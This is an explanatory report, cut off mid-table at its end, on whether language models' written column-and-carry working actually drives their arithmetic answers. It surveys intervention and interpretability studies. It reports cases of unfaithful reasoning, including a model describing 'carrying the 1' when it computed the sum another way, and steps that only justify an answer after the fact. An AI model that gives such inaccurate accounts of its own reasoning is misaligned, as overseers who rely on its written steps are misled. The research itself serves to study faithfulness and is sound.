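# Do written column-and-carry scratchpads determine language models' arithmetic answers?

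## What is a column-and-carry scratchpad, and how can we test whether it determines the answer?

A scratchpad is any intermediate working that a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought. In a column-and-carry scratchpad, the model adds two numbers by the school method, working from right to left and writing a sum digit and a carry for each column before giving the answer.

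A model can often add short numbers without writing anything down, so it might get the sum from the question alone and write out columns that have no effect on its answer. A reader who sees "write 5 carry 1" would still take the carried 1 to be the reason the next column comes out one higher. Experimenters mostly test whether the working matters by altering it and checking whether the answer changes. Few have done this with working laid out in columns. Most altered looser kinds of working, such as running partial sums or solutions to word problems, and results for one format may not apply to another.

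### The column method

Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry that comes into it, with $c_0 = 0$. The school method is then three lines, repeated for each column:

$$r_i = a_i + b_i + c_i$$

$$y_i = r_i \bmod 10$$

$$c_{i+1} = \lfloor r_i / 10 \rfloor$$

Here $r_i$ is the column total, $y_i$ is the digit to write down (the remainder after division by ten), and $c_{i+1}$ is the carry into the next column (the number of whole tens). Two digits and a carry never add up to more than 19, so in addition of two numbers the carry is always 0 or 1. In multiplication by a single digit it can go up to 8. For 167 + 338 the method gives:

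| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Written digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7, 8 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 6, 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1, 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The answer is 505. The tens digits, 6 and 3, add up to 9, and the 1 carried from the units makes 10, so that carry determines both the tens digit and the hundreds digit.

Models write out columns and carries in various ways. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained small models from scratch on several layouts. The shortest layout that shows any working gives each column its own line, with the digit after "A" and the carry after "C". For 167 + 338, it would read A->5, C->1; A->0, C->1; A->5, C->0; and then 505. A more detailed layout also restates the digits still to add and spells out each column total. Larger models need no special training to write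 out their working this way. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, told OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to add the units first and then move leftward, and it wrote out each column with phrases such as "write 0 carry 1".

### How a model writes its answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a short piece of text such as a word or a few digits. The system picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at the current position draw on every earlier position. By the time the model starts writing the final answer to 167 + 338, the earlier positions contain both the question and the working, with its sum digits and carries. The architecture allows the network to compute the answer from either or both.

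The scratchpad is useful because carries move from right to left, while the model writes its answer from left to right. The leading digit comes first even though, as Lee and colleagues point out, it depends on all the digits of both numbers. In 167 + 338, the hundreds digit is 5 rather than 4 only because the units column produces a carry, which makes the tens column carry too. A model that answers directly must work out all the carries internally before it writes anything. With a scratchpad, it needs only two digits and one carry for each line.

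Writing one token at a time also makes the experiments possible, because each token depends only on the text so far. An experimenter can insert any working into the model's output, including wrong carries, and make the model continue from there. No label distinguishes the inserted text from what the model wrote itself.

The details depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Some experimenters put spaces between digits so that each digit is its own token. GPT-OSS-20B handles a three-digit number such as 541 as one token, so it can produce a whole answer in a single step.

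### The 2021 scratchpad experiment

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues introduced the word "scratchpad" to this literature in *Show Your Work* (2021). They wrote the steps of long addition into the training examples. For 29 + 57, the text restated the digits still to add, the sum digits found so far, and the carry, which followed the letter "C". After the units column, it recorded a 6 and a carry of 1.

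The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters, each on 100,000 additions of numbers with 1 to 8 digits. The test set had 10,000 new problems of those lengths, plus 1,000 problems with 9-digit numbers and 1,000 with 10-digit numbers, lengths absent from the training data. Baseline models were trained on questions and sums without the intermediate steps.

Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad learned to add numbers of the lengths they were trained on, while the baselines failed even at 1 billion parameters. On 9- and 10-digit numbers, the baselines failed completely, but the scratchpad models got steadily better with size.

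The scratchpad models' gain seems to come from writing the steps at test time, which the accuracy curves alone do not establish. These models also saw every carry of every example in training, so they might simply have learned addition better. To check this, Nye and colleagues took a model trained with the scratchpad and trained it further to answer directly. It did not significantly outperform the baseline.

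It is still not evidence that the carries cause the answer. Nye and colleagues proposed several reasons why a scratchpad could help. The model can store intermediate results in the text and attend to them later. It also gets more computation on longer problems, since each extra token adds a pass through the network. And each written digit is a definite symbol, which keeps small internal errors from building up. Only some of these reasons require later steps to use the content of earlier ones. Extra computation could raise accuracy even if the carry digits had no effect, and nobody in this experiment changed a carry to see whether the answer changed. The scratchpad's last line also already contained the sum (0 8 6 in the example), so the model may have copied its final answer from that line, whatever the columns above it contributed.

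### Two routes from question to answer

An arithmetic question can influence a model's answer by two routes. It can influence the scratchpad, which then influences the answer. It can also influence the answer directly inside the network, a route this report calls the internal route. Both routes can operate at once.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, put this picture into the terms of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that goes around it. Let $X_0$ be the question and $R_0$ its working, and let $X_1$ and $R_1$ be a slightly different question with its own working. Write $Y_{01}$ for the model's answer when it sees question $X_0$ together with working $R_1$, and likewise for the other pairings. The indirect effect, through the working, and the direct effect,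 around it, are

$$IE = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{01}], \qquad DE = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{10}].$$

Suppose the original question is 167 + 338, which makes 505, and the second question is 167 + 238, which makes 405. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the original question but replaces its columns with those for 167 + 238. An answer of 405 then comes from the columns, and 505 comes from the question. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the question to 167 + 238 and keeps the original columns, so an answer of 405 now comes from the question.

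Paul and colleagues scored both effects as differences in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that models solve in free-form prose, the indirect effect for ChatGPT was 56 percentage points and the direct effect was 1 point. For GPT-4, the figures were 21 and 30. Swapping the working changed ChatGPT's accuracy far more than swapping the question did, whereas GPT-4's answers depended somewhat more on the question. Both models are old and neither wrote columns, but the contrast suggests that how far the working determines the answer varies between language models.

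The balance between the direct and indirect effects also varies within a single model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates both effects for commonsense and science questions with a planted hint pointing to one of the answers. The direct effect typically dominated when the hint was in the question's metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares served as the hint.

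### Influence, need and a true account

People who ask whether a scratchpad "really" produces the answer may be asking about any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim is that the scratchpad influences the answer, so that changing the working changes the answer at least some of the time. A stronger claim is that the model needs the scratchpad and would fail without it. A third claim is that the written steps match the computation in the network. Researchers usually call this property faithfulness.

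Written reasoning can influence a model's answers even when the model scores about as well without it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic on eight multiple-choice tasks. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, the model scored 42% without written reasoning and 43% with it. Yet cutting the reasoning short changed its answers more on LogiQA than on any other task but one.

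A scratchpad can also influence the answer without accurately describing how the model computed it. If a model copies its answer from the last line of the working, the carries higher up may have played no part in producing that line. Conversely, a network could run the school method internally, column by column, and also write it out, so that the scratchpad describes the computation correctly even though the model didn't use it to produce any answer digit. Lanham and colleagues make the general point that reasoning written after the conclusion was already certain, which they call post-hoc, can still be faithful.

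Kang and colleagues compare this to a person who knows 4 + 7 by heart and writes out steps only because someone asked to see them. They call a written step causal if it determines the output and a justification if, like this person's steps, it does not. By these definitions, working must be faithful if every step is causal, but it may or may not be faithful if the steps are only justifications.

Interventions, which are deliberate changes to the written working or to the network's internal state, directly test whether the working influences the answer. With some care, they can also test whether the model needs the working. They can only indirectly test whether the working is a true account of how the model got its answer because, as Lanham and colleagues say of their own tests, we have no separate access to the model's real internal process to compare with the text.

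### Changing one carry

Suppose the working for 167 + 338 begins with the units column, "7 + 8 = 15, write 5 carry 1", and the experimenter changes the carried 1 to a 0. If the rest of the working uses that 0, the tens column gives 6 + 3 + 0 = 9 with nothing to carry, the hundreds column gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the sum is 495. This is the counterfactual answer, the wrong answer that results when the altered digit is kept and every later step is correct.

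The experimenter can calculate this number before running the model. In an addition problem, adding or removing a carry into column $i$ changes the final sum by exactly $10^i$. Here the carry goes into column 1, so removing it lowers the sum by 10. Changing a written sum digit affects only that digit of the answer, because later columns don't use it. If the units digit changes from 5 to 6 and the carry stays the same, the counterfactual answer is 506.

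What would each possible answer show?

If the model answers 495, the altered carry very likely influenced the answer. But dropping a carry is also a common mistake in addition, so the model might have answered 495 without the alteration. To check, we can run the same problem repeatedly with the original scratchpad and count how often the model still answers 495.

A wrong answer other than the one the altered scratchpad implies is harder to interpret. For example, 595 could combine a digit from the scratchpad with one from the model's internal computation, because the 9 in the tens place follows from the altered carry and the 5 in the hundreds place matches the true sum. This interpretation only makes sense if the model writes the digits as separate tokens. An answer like 612 matches neither the scratchpad nor the true sum, which suggests that the odd text disrupted the computation.

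The answer 505 is ambiguous. The network may have computed the sum from the question without using the written columns or carry. It may also have used the written 0 in some part of its computation, then overridden it because it conflicted with something else. Such a repair is compatible with a model that relies on its carries whenever they are right. The network could make the repair by recomputing the column from the question, or by using the working itself, which still reads "7 + 8 = 15" and so implies a carry of 1 despite the written 0.

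When the model can continue writing, its text sometimes shows which it was. Kang and colleagues sorted the continuations of altered additions into four kinds. In Correction, the model points out the error and fixes it. In Follow Through, it carries the error forward and gives the answer that results. In Recovery, it adds a step that makes up the difference, as if the altered number had been part of a longer plan, and reaches the correct sum. In Override, it continues with the wrong number but still states the correct sum. They count Correction and Follow Through as signs that the written steps are part of the computation, and Recovery and Override as signs that the steps justify the answer after the fact. Correction, Recovery and Override all end in the correct sum, 505, so a test that checks only the final answer can't distinguish Correction from the other two.

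Even Correction is ambiguous. The model might reject the 0 because it does not fit the units column, which would be ordinary step-checking. Or it might reject the 0 because the columns would give 495 and the network has already computed 505 internally. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that we cannot tell which from the text.

### The tests

The interventions in this literature come in a handful of types. Each is easy to state for the example.

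- Corruption with an immediate answer. The experimenter changes a digit or carry and then reads off the very next step, or demands the final answer at once. The model has no room to repair the error in writing.
- Corruption with free continuation. The change is the same, but the model writes the rest of the working itself before it answers. It may now correct the carry, follow it, or work around it.
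- Truncation. The working stops early, say after the units column, and the model must answer from what is there. If it already says 505, it did not need the later columns.
- Replacing the whole working. The columns give way to something else: a row of dots, the working for another sum, or the working that another model wrote for the same sum.
- Attention suppression. The text stays intact, but the experimenter prevents later tokens from drawing on a chosen stretch of it, for instance the words "carry 1".
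- Activation patching. Here too the text stays intact. The experimenter runs the model on a second problem without a units carry, such as 161 + 338, saves the internal values at the place where the carry appears, and inserts them at the same place in the run on 167 + 338. The page still reads "carry 1", but the network's internal state is the one that goes with a 0.

One experiment can combine these types. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses logic puzzles and grade-school word problems, corrupts one step and removes every later step. Because a strange edit might disrupt the model merely by being strange, a filter keeps only corruptions that leave the text plausible. The altered version may differ in length from the original by at most two tokens, and on the word problems it may be at most one and a half times as surprising to the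 model.

Another difficulty is that a model can often recover a written number from the lines before it. In the column example, "7 + 8 = 15" sits right beside the carry. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses this by adding a small random offset to the numbers in one step, then prompting for an immediate answer, both with the preceding steps intact and with them perturbed too. A step with minimal effect on the answer counts as "decorative".

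Attention suppression hides a step instead of replacing it with a false one, so the model has no contradiction to correct. But it also provides no counterfactual answer. If "carry 1" is hidden, we can't tell whether the tens digit should be 0 or 9. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) instead measures how much the suppression changes the model's probabilities for later steps and for the answer, and warns that a large change does not necessarily make the answer less accurate.

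Each of these methods may also disturb what it is meant to measure. Kang and colleagues argue from experiments on GPT-OSS-20B that the network can shift its attention away from a number an experimenter has altered, which makes the corrupted step look less important than it is in an undisturbed run. If they are right, corruption tests can understate a model's reliance on its written steps, which weakens findings of low reliance but leaves findings of high reliance fairly safe.

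### Why a fall in accuracy is not enough

The follow rate is a better way to score an intervention than the drop in accuracy, which is the simplest measure. It is the share of interventions after which the model gives the counterfactual answer, or the counterfactual next step if the test covers only the next step.

Suppose a model gets a hundred sums right with its scratchpad, and accuracy drops to 60% when the experimenter flips one carry in each. If all forty wrong answers are off by exactly the amount the altered carry implies, the follow rate is 40%. If they are scattered at random, the follow rate is close to zero and the flipped carry only confused the model. A fall in accuracy shows that the altered text mattered somehow, while a high follow rate shows that the value of one particular digit went into the answer. The direct and indirect effects in *Making Reasoning Matter* are differences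 in accuracy, so they can't distinguish between these two cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, built their experiment around this distinction. They used a non-arithmetic task in which a model had to follow two to six links through a list of invented facts and state each intermediate name. For every step they prepared an alternative with a known final answer, and they counted only flips to exactly that answer. Activation patching on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, flipped the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the same internal values at a random place in the text. The carry example needs a similar control to estimate how often the predicted wrong answer appears by accident.

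They also edited the text on the same items, without patching, and got the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. From the gap between the two results, they conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps. That conclusion seems premature, because patching at one layer probably misses some of the influence. To estimate the method's ceiling, they patched the original fact in the prompt, on which the whole chain depends, and only 83% of answers flipped. Changing the written digits is also a more direct test of whether they determine the answer, though patching is better at showing where in the network the information passes through.

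The follow rate is also limited because it records only the model's top choice. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model that always puts 70% probability on the counterfactual output and 30% on the original. Its follow rate would be 100%, even though the internal route would be active in every run.

### What the model can do with the question alone

These numbers are all hard to interpret without the question-only accuracy, which is how often the model is right when it must answer with no written work. Dalton, for instance, gives the model each addition problem twice, asking once for only the answer and once for step-by-step reasoning.

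Suppose a model answers sums like 167 + 338 correctly 99% of the time without written working. If someone changes the units carry in its scratchpad from 1 to 0 and it still answers 505, it may well have computed the answer internally. If it answers 495, the scratchpad influenced the answer even though the model probably didn't need it. Now suppose the model's accuracy without a scratchpad is close to zero, as it was for the 2021 baselines on 10-digit numbers. A correct answer after the carry is changed can then hardly have come straight from the question. The model must have used the text, either the unaltered parts of the working or new steps it wrote afterwards.

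Across eight tasks, Lanham and colleagues found that the model generally relied more on its written reasoning on tasks where it was less accurate without it. On a set of easy school science questions, the model was right 96% of the time without reasoning, and cutting its reasoning short changed its answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it was right only 28% of the time without reasoning, and cutting its reasoning short changed its answer more than 60% of the time. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its written steps when it cannot do the task without them.

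Question-only accuracy measures whether a model can add two three-digit numbers silently, but the model may not do so while it is also writing out columns. Kang and colleagues chose three-digit addition because it is easy enough that GPT-OSS-20B may not need the steps, so whether it relies on them was an open question. On harder sums, a model would have little choice but to rely on them.

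## What can a model add without writing anything down?

A model can ignore its written carries only if the network can compute the sum another way. It usually can for two- or three-digit numbers, but it often fails when a carry has to pass through several columns. Multiplying longer numbers without written steps mostly requires special training.

### Carries do not have to be found in order

The school method finds the carries one at a time, from right to left, but arithmetic doesn't require this order. Write $s_i = a_i + b_i$ for the sum of the two digits in column $i$, leaving out any carry. Then

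$$c_i = 1 \iff \text{for some } j < i:\ s_j \ge 10 \ \text{ and }\ s_k \ge 9 \text{ for every } k \text{ with } j < k < i.$$

The carry into a column is 1 exactly when the digits in some lower column sum to 10 or more and those in every column between them sum to at least 9. A column whose digits sum to 10 or more produces a carry whatever comes into it, and one whose digits sum to 9 passes on any carry it receives, because 9 + 1 = 10. Conversely, if a carry comes into a column, the column below either produced it alone or summed to 9 and received one from further down. Since nothing comes into the units column, tracing the carry down must lead to a column that produced it alone.

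In 167 + 338, the digits sum to 15 in the units column, 9 in the tens and 4 in the hundreds. The tens column receives a carry because 15 is at least 10. The hundreds column receives a carry because the tens sum to 9 and the units sum to 15. We can work out the carry into the hundreds directly from these sums, without first working out the carry into the tens.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, give a harder case, 633331 + 266667. The digit sums from the right are 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 8, so there are no carries and the answer is 899,998. If the final 7 were a 9, the units would sum to 10, the four 9s would pass the carry along, and every digit of the answer would change, giving 900,000. Wang and colleagues report that ChatGPT 4 is highly likely to answer the original sum with 900,000 or another wrong number beginning with 9 when it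 has to reply directly.

The rule matters because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computing steps it can do in sequence for each token. If it had to find carries one after another, a long enough sum would need more layers than the network has. With the rule, it can add all the columns at once, check every pair of columns for a carry that starts in the lower one and reaches the upper one, note for each column whether any check succeeded, and then add the carries. This takes four steps whether the numbers have three digits or three hundred. Only the number of checks grows, to $n(n+1)/2$ for $n$ columns, or 210 for 20-digit numbers.

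In complexity theory, addition belongs to AC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are limited to the class TC⁰, which contains AC⁰, so fixed depth does not rule addition out. But Wang and colleagues also cite results that addition falls outside formal models of what a single transformer can learn to do at every length. A transformer that adds numbers of a given length in parallel is therefore possible in theory, but training may not find one, and any it does find may fail on longer numbers.

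### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The method a model learns in training may look nothing like the one taught in school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "36+59=". They built a substitute model from 30 million "features", units that each respond to a recognisable kind of input, and mapped which features influence which.

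The map has two main paths. One estimates the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits. Its features act like entries in an addition table, turning "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Together the paths give 95, though neither carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The estimate only has to be within about five of the true sum, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

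The researchers also tested the addition-table features by changing them. The "6 + 9" feature is also active in journal citations, where the model has to add 36 to 1959 to work out that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995. When they swapped it for the "9 + 9" feature, the model's prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8 because 9 + 9 = 18.

They then asked the model to answer in one word, and afterward asked it how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The map for this prompt contained the same features as the map for the bare sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

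The model added without written steps and explained its answer only afterward, so the explanation could not have helped produce it. The experiment does not show what the model would do if it wrote columns first, but it does show that a model can fluently describe carrying when it got the answer another way. The researchers acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are the successes, and that the substitute model they studied only approximates the real one.

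I also don't expect the two paths to be enough for every sum. 899,998 and 900,000 are almost the same size but differ in every digit, so a rough estimate can't determine the first digit of a sum near 900,000.

### How many columns ahead do models look?

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models predict carries by looking only one column ahead. To write the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, a model must determine whether the tens produce a carry, and 4 + 9 = 13 is enough to establish that they do. In 147 + 255 the tens sum to 9, so the carry depends on the units, and a model that reads no further than the tens has to guess.

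They tested Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which are small open models that write one digit per token. They used their hypothesis to predict 97.4% accuracy on the first digit of a three-digit sum, because only one of the 19 possible column sums, 9, forces a guess. That calculation treats the 19 sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, produced by 10 of the 100 digit pairs, so the prediction should be about 95%. Without worked examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B scored 94.0%, Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2%, and Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%, higher than both predictions.

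The sums were also sorted by their carries into sets of 100. Mistral-7B got 99% or 100% of the answers right where one column was enough to decide the carry. Its accuracy dropped when the tens digits summed to 9, because the carry into the hundreds then depended on the units. It got 77% right when the units carried (246 + 155) and 71% when they did not (256 + 142). Gemma-2-9B scored 94% and 80% on those two sets.

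The errors occur where the hypothesis predicts, but they are too rare for a strict one-column limit. A model with no information about the units could not tell the two hard sets apart. Guessing "carry" more often would raise its score on one set and lower it on the other, so its two scores could not add up to much more than 100%. Mistral-7B's add up to 148% and Gemma-2-9B's to 174%. Baeumel and colleagues attribute Gemma-2-9B's high score on the first set to a habit of carrying when unsure, but that habit would have given it a low score on the second. The models therefore seem to use some information about the units, at least for three-digit numbers.

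Their intervention is good evidence for the one-column part of the mechanism. While Gemma-2-9B worked on 347 + 231 = 578, they set the neurons associated with the tens digit to the values those neurons have for 347 + 482, where the tens carry. The probability of the correct hundreds digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. The written text was unchanged, so the network has an internal carry signal and uses it.

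### The attention heads that move carries

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that handle carries over longer distances. They sorted sums by how many columns a carry travels (one in 44 + 28, four in 35556 + 24447). They then tested individual attention heads, the parallel units (32 per layer in Mistral-7B) that a network uses to read earlier text. In a sum that doesn't carry, they replaced a head's values with those from a sum that does.

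At a distance of one column, a few attention heads in the middle layers could shift the probability of the carried digit by about 50 percentage points. At two columns, the largest shift was about 2 points. Disabling the two most influential heads mostly left the models able to add digits but unable to carry, so they gave a digit one too low. Disabling random heads in the same layer had little effect.

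| Model | Accuracy, carry travels 1 column | Same, two key heads disabled | 4 columns | 10 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 30.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 48.2% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 80.6% | 25.2% |

The same check shows that little information about the carry gets across four columns. Mistral-7B scored 30.0% on the sums with a carry and 80.2% on matching sums with a run of 9s but no carry. The total, 110%, is close to what a model would get if it had no information about the end of the run.

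Adjusting the attention of these heads while the model ran raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. The researchers' program worked out from the digits whether a carry would arrive and from where, then strengthened or cut the matching heads, so the gain shouldn't be read as latent skill. The heads can deliver a carry if something directs them to the right column, but finding that column is a large part of what the model can't do.

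Training can supply some of the missing part. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on sums built to include carries that travel up to ten columns, it got 92% of the ten-column cases right. One head now attended directly to the column where the carry starts, and another seemed to compare digits before the equals sign and direct the first head to that column. Disabling the comparing head cut accuracy on ten-column carries to 54%, about chance, but didn't affect accuracy on one- and two-column carries. This mechanism resembles the parallel rule, which amounts to finding the nearest lower column that doesn't sum to 9 and checking whether it carries. Accuracy still dropped sharply when carries went further than those built into the training sums.

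### Long additions in frontier models

Larger commercial models also lose accuracy as numbers grow. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked seven systems to add two random numbers and "write just the answer", with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most systems already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. All got much worse with length except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short program.

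Two types of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways and adds the wrong digits together. In a close carry error, it carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10, counting any incoming carry. Opus 4.1 mostly got close carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) similarly interprets a digit that is one too low as a lost carry and a digit that is one too high as an extra carry.

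Close carries include more than the cases a one-column lookahead can't resolve. For example, 5 + 5 with no incoming carry is a close carry, but a model could resolve it from that column alone.

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of these errors. At each close carry the system goes wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, so a sum with $n$ close carries comes out right with probability

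$$(1-p)^n.$$

About a fifth of columns are close carries. If $p$ were 2%, a 20-digit sum with four close carries would be correct 92% of the time, and a 100-digit sum with twenty would be correct 67% of the time.

To test this, they took sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They set $p$ for each system to match its overall error rate, so agreement on that rate is not evidence that errors are independent. They therefore looked at where the first error occurred. If errors are independent, a system gets exactly $i$ close carries right before its first mistake with probability $p(1-p)^i$. The observed positions were often close to this prediction, and closest for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Several systems did better than predicted on the last close carry, near the units.

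It is less clear how much of this addition was done without written work, because the instruction limited only the visible reply. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B have no separate reasoning stage, so their results are the clearest evidence about adding without writing. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models can write hidden reasoning before they reply, and Claude Opus 4.1 can if the user switches it on. Bie and colleagues refer to "frontier reasoning models" but do not report the reasoning settings, so some of the errors may have happened in hidden reasoning or in copying from it. All the systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

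### Training the written steps away

Multiplication is a harder test because each digit of the product depends on many pairs of digits. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) taught a model that needed written steps to multiply without them. They first trained it to write the partial products. For 12 × 34, these are 48 and 360, which add up to 408. Then they removed the written steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, and kept training after each removal until the model went straight from question to answer.

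With GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model of 117 million parameters, accuracy was as follows.

| Digits in each number | Trained with written steps | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The right-hand model writes only the answer, even for 9-digit numbers, where the written version used 246 tokens of working. So a model may fail to multiply directly even if its network is large enough to do so. GPT-4 got 4% of the 4-digit problems right when it had to answer directly after five examples, and 77% with written steps.

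The method has limits. On 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do all the steps without writing them down, though it kept over 70% accuracy at four times the speed when it skipped writing some of them. On the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, the larger Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 51% after training that gradually removed them, and 38% when trained on answers only.

The steps here are partial products rather than columns with carries. Training also used 808,000 problems for each size of number, and ordinary models are not trained this way. The result shows what a model could compute internally, but not how chatbots do arithmetic.

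Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of such a model in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained a tiny network, with two layers of four attention heads each, on 4-digit multiplication. It reached 100% accuracy when they gradually removed the written steps during training, but stayed at about 1% when they trained it on answers only. A 12-layer network trained on answers only also stayed at about 1%.

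Their analysis uses a running total for each digit of the product. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry into position $k$, the total is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}.$$

In column multiplication, the running total for each column is the sum of its digit products plus the carry from the previous column. The last digit of that total is the answer digit, and the remaining digits are the next carry. For 12 × 34, the totals are 8, then 4 + 6 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. Bai and colleagues compared a network that learned to multiply with one that failed, and could read the running total from the successful network's internal state far more accurately. In the successful network, heads in the first layer each looked at one pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position in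 the text. Heads in the second layer then collected the products needed for the current digit.

The failed network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one quickly, then the third-lowest, and never the four in the middle. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck before it finds the distant digit pairs those positions depend on. They checked this by also training the network to predict the running total at each position. Accuracy rose to 99% with no written steps at any point.

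Model size may matter more than these tiny networks suggest, since Deng and colleagues list a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy on 4-digit multiplication without written steps. The explanation is also disputed. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) contends that the distance between digits comes from writing the numbers in a line. When the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step uses only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

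The layout of the answer can also make a difference. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small multiplication network has a space before each digit of its answer and uses it to hold the incoming carry. The space has no digit content, much like the filler tokens other researchers have used in place of written reasoning.

### Does the network use values it never writes?

Reading a running total or a carry from a network's internal state does not prove that the network uses it. The usual tool for such readings is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover some quantity from internal activations. A probe for the sum of two digits might succeed only because the activations encode the two digits, from which the probe can compute the sum itself.

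*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows how serious this problem is. Merin compared prompts that differed in a single token and found that the varied token always left a readable trace at the end of the prompt, even when it was an irrelevant colour word.

Merin then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, uses an intermediate value in two-step problems with single-digit numbers. For example, given b = 3 + 2 and a = 2 + b, the model must answer 7 directly, without writing that b is 5. The model got 69% of such problems right, and a probe could read the value of b just before the answer 74% of the time.

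To test whether the model relied on b, Merin paired problems that have the same answer but reach it differently, such as b = 2 + 2 and a = 3 + b, where a is also 7. Merin then replaced the network's state at all five positions between b's equation and the start of the answer with the state from the partner problem. If those positions carried the value of b, the model would now use 4 instead of 5 in the first problem and answer 6. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.2% to 0.3% of 1,000 pairs. Replacing the state at the token of the digit that differed between the two problems produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90%.

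So the model did not seem to work out b and carry it forward to the answer. It drew on the original digits up to layer 23 of 28 and may have looked up the result for all three digits together. When the paired problems had different answers, the same replacement produced the partner's answer in 8% of pairs, so Merin does not rule out a weak early trace of the answer.

Models can use unwritten values in other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B never writes the country's name when asked for the capital of the country that contains a given city. When Merin replaced the model's internal representation of the country, at the city's name, with that of another country, the model gave the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 cases.

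Merin's problems involve no column carries, and the arithmetic result comes from one model. The warning about probes still applies to carries, including those Dalton probed in the open model Olmo 3 as it wrote out additions. The best evidence for an internal carry comes from interventions by Baeumel et al. and Wang et al., which changed the network's state and shifted the answer digit by one. This evidence is strong for carries from the neighbouring column, but for carries from further away, the interventions had almost no effect in ordinary pretrained models.

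## Must the written digits be correct, or is it enough that something is written?

The 2021 scratchpad experiment did not show whether written columns help through their content or only because each extra token lets the network do more computation. If only the extra computation matters, wrong digits should work as well as right ones. Researchers have tested this with random digits in training data, faulty examples in prompts, and rows of dots in place of working. Most of these experiments change the training data or prompt examples rather than the working the model writes when it answers, which limits what they show about that working.

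### Training on random digits and carries

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the column format. They trained NanoGPT, a small network of 10.6 million parameters, from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. They used the shortest scratchpad layout, with one line for each column. In three altered versions of the training data, they replaced the sum digits, the carries or both with random values, but always left the final answer correct. This is their example for 686 + 886:

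| Training data | Units | Tens | Hundreds | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
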